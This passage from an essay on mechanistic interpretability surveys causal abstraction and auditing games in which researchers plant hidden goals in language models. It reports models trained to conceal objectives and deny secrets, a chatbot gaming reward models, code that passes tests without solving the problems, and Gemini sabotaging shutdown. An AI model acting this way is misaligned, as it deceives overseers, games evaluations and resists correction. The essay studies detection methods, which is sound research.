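Saying that the model knows arithmetic doesn't explain its mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, contrary to Nikankin and colleagues' initial hypothesis that it fails when too few rules apply. But the rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer on those problems. An observer can therefore expect mistakes where this support is weak, but can't tell from the numbers in the problem how strong it is and has to measure it. This makes the mechanism less useful for prediction than the Pizza method, which lets an observer identify the vulnerable pairs in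 advance.

Llama3-8B receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input has no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

The 2025 Anthropic paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces a similar division of labour in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum at roughly 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95. If the estimate were too far out, the model would probably give a wrong answer that still ends in 5, such as 85 or 105. A schoolchild who forgot to carry would also write 85, but that mistake would not produce 105.

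When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. An observer can explain this by saying that the model knows how people add and gave their method as its own. Although the reply is good evidence of what the model knows about arithmetic lessons, it is poor evidence of how the model adds. Experimenters have tested the accuracy of such self-reports more generally, using models in which they planted hidden knowledge.

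More recent work has found something closer to a single algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the heuristics experiments. This model places numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units. It uses the same ordinary decimal addition even when the problem is about months, weekdays or the time of day. If these tasks share the same machinery, damaging it should cause mistakes in all of them at once, whereas separate rules for each task could fail independently.

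The two findings may overlap more than their descriptions suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers looks like a narrow rule when studied alone, but it could also be part of a circle that repeats every two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues had considered earlier evidence for such circles and judged them to be only part of the mechanism.

### Causal abstraction

Many of these arguments rely on the same kind of test. Researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as their account predicts. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, makes this test precise.

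One kind of experiment starts with a high-level model *H*, a small set of named variables with rules for computing each one from the others. Suppose the claim is that a network *N* adds two-digit numbers by carrying. *H* then has a variable *K*, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. An alignment assigns *K* to some part of the network, such as one direction in the activations of a certain layer.

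The test uses two problems, a base and a source. Take 42 + 36 as the base and 47 + 38 as the source:

1. In *H*, the source has *K* = 1 and the base has *K* = 0. Setting *K* to 1 while *H* solves the base changes its answer from 78 to 88.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations that the alignment assigns to *K*.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let it finish.
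4. If it answers 88, it has passed on this pair.

Overwriting activations in this way is called an interchange intervention. The table program, which never carries, also prints 78 for the base, but swapping any one of its intermediate results will not make it print 88. The test can therefore distinguish between programs that give the same answer to the original problem.

Write *N*(*b*; *K* ← *s*) for the network's answer to base *b* after the swap from source *s*, and *H*(*b*; *K* ← *s*) for the high-level model's answer. *H* is a causal abstraction of *N*, under the given alignment, if

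*N*(*b*; *K* ← *s*) = *H*(*b*; *K* ← *s*) for every *b* and *s*

When *H* has several variables, the equation must also hold when any combination of them is swapped. Real networks rarely satisfy it for every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the two answers agree. If they agree on 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 90%.

In this example *H* is an algorithm, so it belongs to Newell's symbol level, but a researcher can put a knowledge-level claim in the same form. One variable of *H* stands for what the agent believes, another for its goal, and the rule for the output is the principle of rationality. For the Othello network, the belief would be the state of the board and the goal a legal move. The edits that changed one disc tested this informally, by checking whether the network's moves were then legal on the altered board. If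 the equation holds, the ascribed belief predicts what the network does even when someone changes that belief inside the network, and the alignment shows where the network holds it. That would give Newell's observer the link to a lower level that he wanted.

But *H* contains only the variables that someone thought to include, while a system's knowledge, as Newell defines it, has no fixed list of items. A researcher can use causal abstraction to check one piece of knowledge at a time.

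### Alignments that fit too much

A researcher who may choose any alignment can make almost anything pass the test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some alignment maps any network perfectly to any algorithm. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every output, some setting of the activations produces it. A complicated enough alignment can then do all the adding itself, as a powerful enough probe could. It works out the input from the activations, calculates what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and finds activations that make the network give that answer.

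The paper also shows the problem in practice. With flexible alignments, its experiments reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. As with probes, researchers therefore need to compare the trained network with an untrained copy.

One remedy is to restrict the alignment, for example to a linear one, which uses only weighted sums of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that the problem doesn't arise with linear alignments. However, they may miss information that a network uses but stores in a more complicated way.

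A restricted alignment can also fail because a researcher describes the task in the wrong terms, as when linear probes looked for black and white discs in Othello. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives another example in a network that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks with the frequencies that suit addition and found that the networks seemed to use all of them, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. The paper relabels each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed base to get that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, as is 8. After the relabelling, the network turns out to use only a few frequencies and to add exponents on circles. The relabelling doesn't seem like cheating, because it is the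 same for every network and would not make random weights any simpler.

Another reply is to require that an explanation generalise. Researchers can fit the alignment on some pairs of problems and test it on others, preferably of an unfamiliar kind. This catches an alignment that has only memorised the right swaps. An alignment that has learned to carry out the algorithm would still pass, so the test works best with a limit on complexity. Researchers can also require *H* to predict what the unaltered network does on new problems, including its mistakes. *H* would fail this test on a network with random weights, since that network can't add.

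Even with sensible limits, more than one explanation may remain possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests two ways of finding a mechanism. Researchers can first find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, called a circuit, and then interpret it, or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search for activations that match it. Neither way gave a unique answer in the experiments. The first found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. The second found several algorithms that aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm that aligned with different parts of it.

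Some of this variety is harmless. If a network has two circuits that can each perform the task, both descriptions may be correct, and one circuit can serve as a backup for the other. The variety matters more when two algorithms pass the same tests but predict different answers elsewhere. An experimenter can then look for a problem or a swap on which their predictions differ, as Stander and colleagues did when they changed how units treat negative totals. The paper itself questions whether an explanation needs to be unique, and points to a framework that checks explanations against several criteria at once. An engineer who wants to predict failures can use any explanation that predicts them, but someone who wants to know whether the network really carries the 1 will need a unique answer, at least at that level of detail.

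### The trace that always exists

A researcher can always give a correct mechanistic explanation by writing down every multiplication and addition that the network performs on a given input. If *H* is the network itself and each unit is aligned with itself, this full trace scores 100% on every swap.

A complete trace of a network's computation explains little because it includes every detail. For Llama3-8B, tracing a single step of text generation would involve billions of multiplications. A reader who had the trace for 226 − 68 would still have to do the whole computation again to predict the output for 227 − 68. Nor would the trace show what the network has in common with another that adds in the same way. Like a list of everything a system has done, it is accurate but too long to pass Dennett's test for a real pattern.

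Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They wrote programs that take a network and an explanation of it, and prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The simplest program ignores the explanation and runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. This gives the exact accuracy, but it would be impractical for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Their explanation of the shuffling networks implies that an idealised network treats all pairs alike, so a program can check the idealised network on one pair and then calculate how far the real one could depart from it.

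Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The exhaustive check took 2.20 seconds on average and the shorter proof 0.75 seconds. The shorter proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, although those networks also answered correctly. A program based on the card-position account guaranteed nothing for any network. That is not strong evidence against the account, because they had to fill its gaps with worst-case assumptions, some of which may have been too pessimistic.

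When Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks for which their proof had failed, they found that many lacked some of the pairs of points their explanation required, or combined them inconsistently. These networks could all combine shuffles, and their units had the properties that both earlier teams had reported. Wu and colleagues discovered that the explanation did not fit them only because they tried to prove something from it.

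## Tests on models whose hidden knowledge or goal was planted

Claims that a language model is hiding a fact or pursuing a secret goal are hard to check, because normally nobody knows the right answer. Experimenters can solve this by training a particular fact or goal into a model and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it, which researchers call an auditing game. If an investigator reports that the model is trying to get high scores from its grader, the experimenters can check whether that is the goal they trained in.

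### A chatbot that plays to its grader

The best-known game is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues gave their chatbot the hidden goal of saying whatever reward models score highly, even where the scores are mistaken.

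*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chatbot was trained. It first trained on invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the chatbot to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

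Marks and colleagues kept the other five biases for a test. The chatbot's training had included text about these biases but no reward for acting on them, yet it tended to act on them too. An observer could have predicted this by assuming that the chatbot knew the biases and wanted high scores, but not by assuming that it had 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the goal using the chatbot's odd behaviour, features from sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the chatbot and did not identify the goal.

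Robert Wiblin, summarizing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, counts the game as a success for sparse autoencoders because teams that used them won. But those teams also had the incriminating documents. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the tool was mainly a complicated way of searching the data.

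### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted simpler secrets. One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another gives advice that suits a woman, or in a second version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows an instruction given in code, such as to reply in Polish, but never reveals what the code says. The secret word and the gender appear nowhere in the training data, so the first two models had to infer them. Cywiński and colleagues checked that they had, for instance by asking the first model to give hints about any word it liked. It consistently chose its secret word.

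The investigator, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one investigative method. When the exchange was a direct request for the secret, the best methods used only text. In prefilling, the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes it. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instruction.

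Methods that read activations also helped with those two secrets, but less. These methods list the words or sparse-autoencoder features that are most active while the model answers. Cywiński and colleagues ran a control on more ordinary prompts, reading the activations of the original model, before the secret was planted. This helped the investigator only with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

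Almost no method recovered the secret word when the prompt asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the word, so the activations often don't contain it. In Chalmers's terms, the knowledge stays dispositional in those cases, so methods that read activations can't find it.

In an earlier draft of the paper, reading activations looked much more effective at finding the secret word, partly because of how Cywiński and colleagues had planted it. Their training data contained no unrelated conversation, and the model's activations leaned towards the secret. They later added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data to remove this bias.

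### Fourteen behaviours and 56 models

Findings from a few models may depend on such details, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied them in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, one stricter than the other, which produced 56 models in total.

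An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and sampled user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
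| Conversation and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Without the helper, they did no better than conversation, partly because the agent neglected them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

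Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference when the models had learned from demonstrations instead. On models with the stricter training, the agent's success rate was three or four percentage points lower with these tools than with conversation alone. Success depended as much on the target model as on the tool, ranging from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest when averaged over all tools.

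Some tools had large effects on individual models that the averages do not show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used activations helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

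The agent sometimes found relevant evidence but didn't reach the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the agent generously, counting a run as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An investigator studying an unfamiliar model would have to work out which guess to believe.

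### Turning activations into sentences

Someone still has to interpret a list of active features. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to skip that step with LatentQA, in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations. To make training examples, they gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained the question-answering model to answer questions about the instruction from those activations.

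Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, their oracles practised yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is favourable, and guessing the words just before or after the recorded activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholders, and at each placeholder the researchers change the oracle's own activations *h* to

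*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is a recorded activation vector and ‖*v*‖ is its length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* and adds it to *h*. The output is an ordinary sentence, such as a statement of the model's goal, so it is closer to Chalmers's thought logging than a probe's output is.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had planted in models, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from any model with a planted secret. The oracles identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secrets.

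### When the translator answers for itself

An oracle is a capable language model, so it may work out the right answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. It might, for example, reconstruct the text that the other model was processing (text inversion) and answer from that. If a review calls a film a delight, the oracle can tell from those words alone that the review is favourable. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving translators the original text without the activations. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing.

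One way to rule out text inversion is to ask about facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, ran them on a sentence giving only a person's name, and asked the oracle about tastes such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for oracles without the special training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the oracles could not have got the answers from the name alone.

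According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the oracles' answers are often too vague to refute, and when users press for details, the oracles confidently make them up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training, mainly with better practice questions, but their oracles still made things up frequently. They recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the filtered oracle would give 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right answers without the filter. The filter removes guesses that vary between attempts but can't remove a wrong answer that the oracle gives every time.

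An oracle can also detect more than its answers show. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Bauer and colleagues then compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" in each case. When they paired a sycophantic case with a non-sycophantic one, the oracle leaned more towards "yes" on the sycophantic case about 83% of the time.

### A translation that has to work backwards

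Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question, since it can suggest an answer. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation *h* into a short written description. The other, which sees only the description, produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. After a first stage in which both copies learn from text summaries by another model, they train together to make the estimate as close as possible. The measure of success is

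1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A pair that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score means that the description carries information about the activation, but individual claims in it can still be false. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, so the error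 rate for claims about what the model believes or wants could be different.

Checking those claims requires evidence from outside the translation. One test is to edit the translation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the translations mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to change a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

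A second test is to change the situation in a way that should change the belief. Translations of Opus 4.6's activations often suggested that it suspected a test, even when it wrote nothing of the kind. If these translations are right, they should mention tests less often when the prompt is more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made eleven evaluations more realistic, and the share of transcripts whose translations suggested this suspicion fell or stayed the same in every one, although some of the differences could be due to chance. This supports using the translations to compare situations, but it doesn't show how strongly the model believed anything.

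They also gave their method to an AI agent investigating a version of Marks and colleagues' chatbot. The agent could then discover the planted goal without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Some translations named the fake study. But the translator had started as a copy of the chatbot, so it had already learned the contents of the invented documents. It might have supplied the study's name from its training after detecting something vaguer in the activations. That would still help show an investigator what the chatbot had learned, but it is weaker evidence of what the chatbot was representing at that moment. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles avoid the problem because they start from the model as it was before the secret was added. For a goal that arose gradually in ordinary training, there may be no such copy.

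### Asking the model about itself

If a translator is a copy of the model, an investigator might as well ask the model directly. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in gambles, using examples that never described this as risk-seeking. When asked afterwards to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model gave answers such as "bold". Models trained to choose safer options called themselves cautious. The models in *AuditBench* also often admitted their planted behaviours until further training taught them not to.

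A model could give such answers by inferring what it is like from what it tends to say, without access to its internal states. Jack Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, tested for access more directly. He added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing injected, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If 10 of 1,000 trials had an injected concept, the model would detect about two of them and might raise up to 30 false alarms.

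Training may improve on this. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) taught models to explain parts of their own computation, such as what a feature responds to or how replacing an activation would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that the models explained their own computations better than other models could. Researchers can check such explanations by making the replacement. They have no equally direct check on a model's account of its goals, and Claude's textbook account of how it adds shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong. Pushing activations towards honesty doesn't solve this. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried it, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

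### Planted and ordinary knowledge

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted secret may be easier to find than anything a model picks up in ordinary training. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic leaves clear traces of that topic in the activations, which misled Cywiński and colleagues in their first draft. Planted knowledge can also produce inconsistent answers. The models that had learned the tastes of fictional people were right more than 80% of the time on open questions, but close to chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. By Chalmers's test of consistent answers, these models may not have had stable beliefs about the people, so an oracle's failure to find such beliefs is hard to interpret.

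Experimenters can partly answer the objection by planting the same knowledge or goal in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and trusting a method only if it works on all the resulting models. None of their tools passed that test. On the hardest group of models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best improved on it by only about two percentage points.

A better reply is to use the method on behaviour that nobody planted, then check the resulting explanation against a record that could prove it wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt pointed to Russia. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt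 translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence for the explanation, but it is one case the researchers selected, so it can't give a success rate as an auditing game can.

A method's failure on a simple planted secret, such as a favourite food, is more informative than its success, because such secrets are supposed to be easy to find. This is less clear for the models in *AuditBench* with the stricter training against confession. Their developers rewarded them specifically for hiding one behaviour from the kinds of prompt an investigator would try, whereas a model that got its goal from ordinary training may never have been trained to hide it.

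## Which level interpretability researchers say they should explain

Auditing games provide mixed evidence about where to look for a model's goals. In the best-known game, the team that could only talk to the chatbot failed to find its goal, but across the 56 models of *AuditBench*, the most successful tools used only text. Interpretability researchers also have to choose where to start. Some start from a network's mechanisms and work upward, while others start from properties such as honesty and work downward. Others pick whatever method suits the task, or try to combine levels.

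Few interpretability researchers use Newell's terms. Most speak of bottom-up and top-down research or use Marr's levels. But many want to answer knowledge-level questions, such as whether a model is trying to deceive its users.

### Working upward from mechanisms

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the first to try to reverse-engineer networks systematically. He wants to study them "without a priori theories" (quoted in Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*). Researchers split a network into the smallest parts they can, work out what each part does by observing and disturbing it, and build upward until they can explain the network's behaviour. In an early image network, for example, they found a unit that detects cars partly from the wheels underneath.

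Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares testing a model by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is obviously not enough. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic had by then found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

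To say that a model tends to deceive is to describe what it believes and what it wants others to believe. So Amodei is arguing that researchers need low-level evidence to find a knowledge-level description, not that they should do without one.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had published a long critique of interpretability, doubted that the method could get that far. In a public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023), he cited a study that examined only how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selects "John" or "Mary" to continue a sentence. The circuit was already large, but it did not account for all of the model's performance, and it left out how the model predicts that a name should come next. Segerie thought that deception might be spread so widely through a model that no single part of it would be deceptive.

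Lucius Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, replied that such studies divide networks into the wrong parts. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop could not explain the Safari browser by looking for a Safari transistor. They would first have to recover something like program code. He argued that a network also contains something like code because it works on new data even when it has more weights than training examples. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has weights, would fit its training text and fail on anything else. A function that works on new data must be simple in some sense, so he expects the network to have a description much shorter than its weights. Someone who found that description could write a language model in Python without training a network.

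Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but pointed out that people may not be able to understand a description even if it is short. A commenter on the debate added that reducing a trillion numbers to 100 million would still leave far too many. Bushnaq accepted only one existing result, the one on modular addition, as a probably correct account of a network.

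The programme's supporters are open about how much remains to be done. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is about the programme's unsolved problems. Its co-authors include Bushnaq and Neel Nanda, although Nanda no longer expects anyone to reverse-engineer a large model completely.

### Working downward from high-level properties

In representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers choose a concept, find where a network represents it and edit that representation. For this reason, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) call it top-down. A researcher interested in honesty could look for a direction in the activations that separates honest from dishonest answers, then shift the activations along it, without knowing how the network computes either kind of answer.

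Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, attack the bottom-up programme more directly. They argue that years of effort have given no insight into AI behaviour because the programme rests on a flawed assumption. They cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to deprioritise sparse autoencoders as evidence that experts are losing confidence.

Researchers dispute whether people can explain a complex system by studying its parts. He et al., who favour working both top-down and bottom-up, give the example of a flock of birds. Each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours, and nobody could discover that rule by studying a single bird. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

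The claim of "no insight" is too strong for small networks, where researchers who knew the mechanism could predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong. The claim is harder to rebut for large language models, because researchers have found the mechanisms behind only a few narrow abilities.

Starting from a concept has its own risk, because the network may not use the same categories as the researcher. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on the Othello network, which represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Vilas and colleagues warn that top-down findings can mislead when researchers don't test the assumptions behind them, since different mechanisms can produce the same observation. In *AuditBench*, pushing activations along a direction labelled "honesty" often made models falsely report faults in themselves, so the direction evidently had other effects too.

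Working upward from the implementation also requires assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the activations. A researcher who starts from a concept such as honesty has at least stated an assumption that others can test.

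### Choosing the method by the task

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped for complete reverse engineering. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda used to see a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. In December 2025 he announced that his team had changed course. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team now tries to solve problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks.

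A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test. If the goal is to detect hidden motives in future models, for example, the proxy might be how often a method finds a motive that experimenters planted. The team begins with the simplest methods, such as changing prompts, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and develops more complicated ones only when those fail. When Gemini resisted shutdown, reading its reasoning and varying the prompt seemed to settle the question, so the team stopped there.

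Simple methods have done well by this standard. In experiments by Nanda's team, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the requests were worded to get past the model's refusals. A probe uses little enough compute to run on every reply, while a second language model acting as a monitor might use a hundred times as much. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects when it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

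This approach may discourage work whose value nobody can predict. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that measurement will crowd out understanding, because interpretability methods take more resources to run than text-only methods but are judged on the same score, so only work that scores well will survive. The essay also faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented.

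*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, then look for a proxy task to check what they have found. This answers the objection only for discoveries that come fairly quickly. Three teams took about two years to reach the current account of how a tiny network combines shuffles, and it isn't obvious what proxy task would have kept them working on it. The essay is also too critical of natural language autoencoders, which helped researchers find the training examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian.

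Proxy tasks also don't resolve Amodei's worry, because a method that works on today's models may fail on one that deceives in a new way. Nanda accepts this limitation. He thinks no method will prove that a model is not deceptive, and wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards.

### Combining levels

He and colleagues think researchers need all three of Marr's levels, although not in every study. For deception, they would ask at the computational level what function deceiving serves for the model, what counts as lying, and what decides whether the model lies in a given case. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they would ask which layers and units do this. They found that most research had concentrated on implementation and that the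 computational level was the least explored.

Vilas and colleagues explain how work at one level can guide work at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood the function of those circuits much better once they had a theory of the steps that speech recognition requires. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a similar theory might have helped researchers who tried to edit facts in language models. Those researchers knew which layers mattered for recalling a fact but had no step-by-step account of recall, and their edits did not work as one would expect from knowing the layers.

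Davies and Khakzar divide mechanistic work into semantic interpretation, which concerns what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which concerns what it does with those representations. They compare the field's shift to studying networks' internals with psychology's move away from behaviourism in the 1960s, but regard behavioural and mechanistic explanations as complementary.

The levels are hard to tell apart in a language model, though, so a claim that the field neglects one of them means little unless its author says where the borders lie. He et al. put circuits at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use that level for matrix multiplication and the chips that perform it, and say that researchers already know essentially everything about it. He et al. would therefore place a study of the circuit for adding 36 and 59 at the implementation level, while Ayonrinde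 and Jaburi would place it at the algorithmic level. Davies and Khakzar also note that earlier writers had applied Marr's levels to training, so that "the algorithm" meant the procedure that adjusts the weights.

Researchers who treat the levels as a list of questions can ask what a circuit computes, by what steps and in which units, without deciding whether the circuit counts as algorithm or implementation. The border between levels matters more to anyone who claims that one level is the right one to explain.

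### Could a knowledge-level explanation count as mechanistic?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations must meet. The table applies these conditions to Google DeepMind's explanation of the shutdown tests, which is that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown because it believed finishing its task took priority.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the Gemini explanation meet it? |
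|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network, not a larger system that includes tools or written reasoning | Not as tested, since the evidence came from prompts and the chain of thought |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist, not just to useful idealisations | Only if the belief is a real state of the network |
| Causal-mechanistic | It follows the process from cause to effect without gaps | No, since it gives a reason for the action and skips the steps |
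| Falsifiable | Evidence could show it to be wrong | Yes, since continued resistance after the clarified prompt would have refuted it |

The causal condition is the hardest for any knowledge-level explanation to meet, because the principle of rationality does not specify a process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations that cite a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood."

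They also require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation that matches only the network's outputs has a weaker property, behavioural faithfulness. On single-digit sums, "it knows addition" is behaviourally faithful to both the table program and the carrying program, but it doesn't match either program's steps.

A knowledge-level claim can still become part of a mechanistic explanation. For the Othello network, the edits to the board representation show that "it knows the board" refers to a real state that affects what the network does. The explanation then uses units that detect patterns of discs where the knowledge-level account used the principle of rationality, so it includes a good deal of the implementation level.

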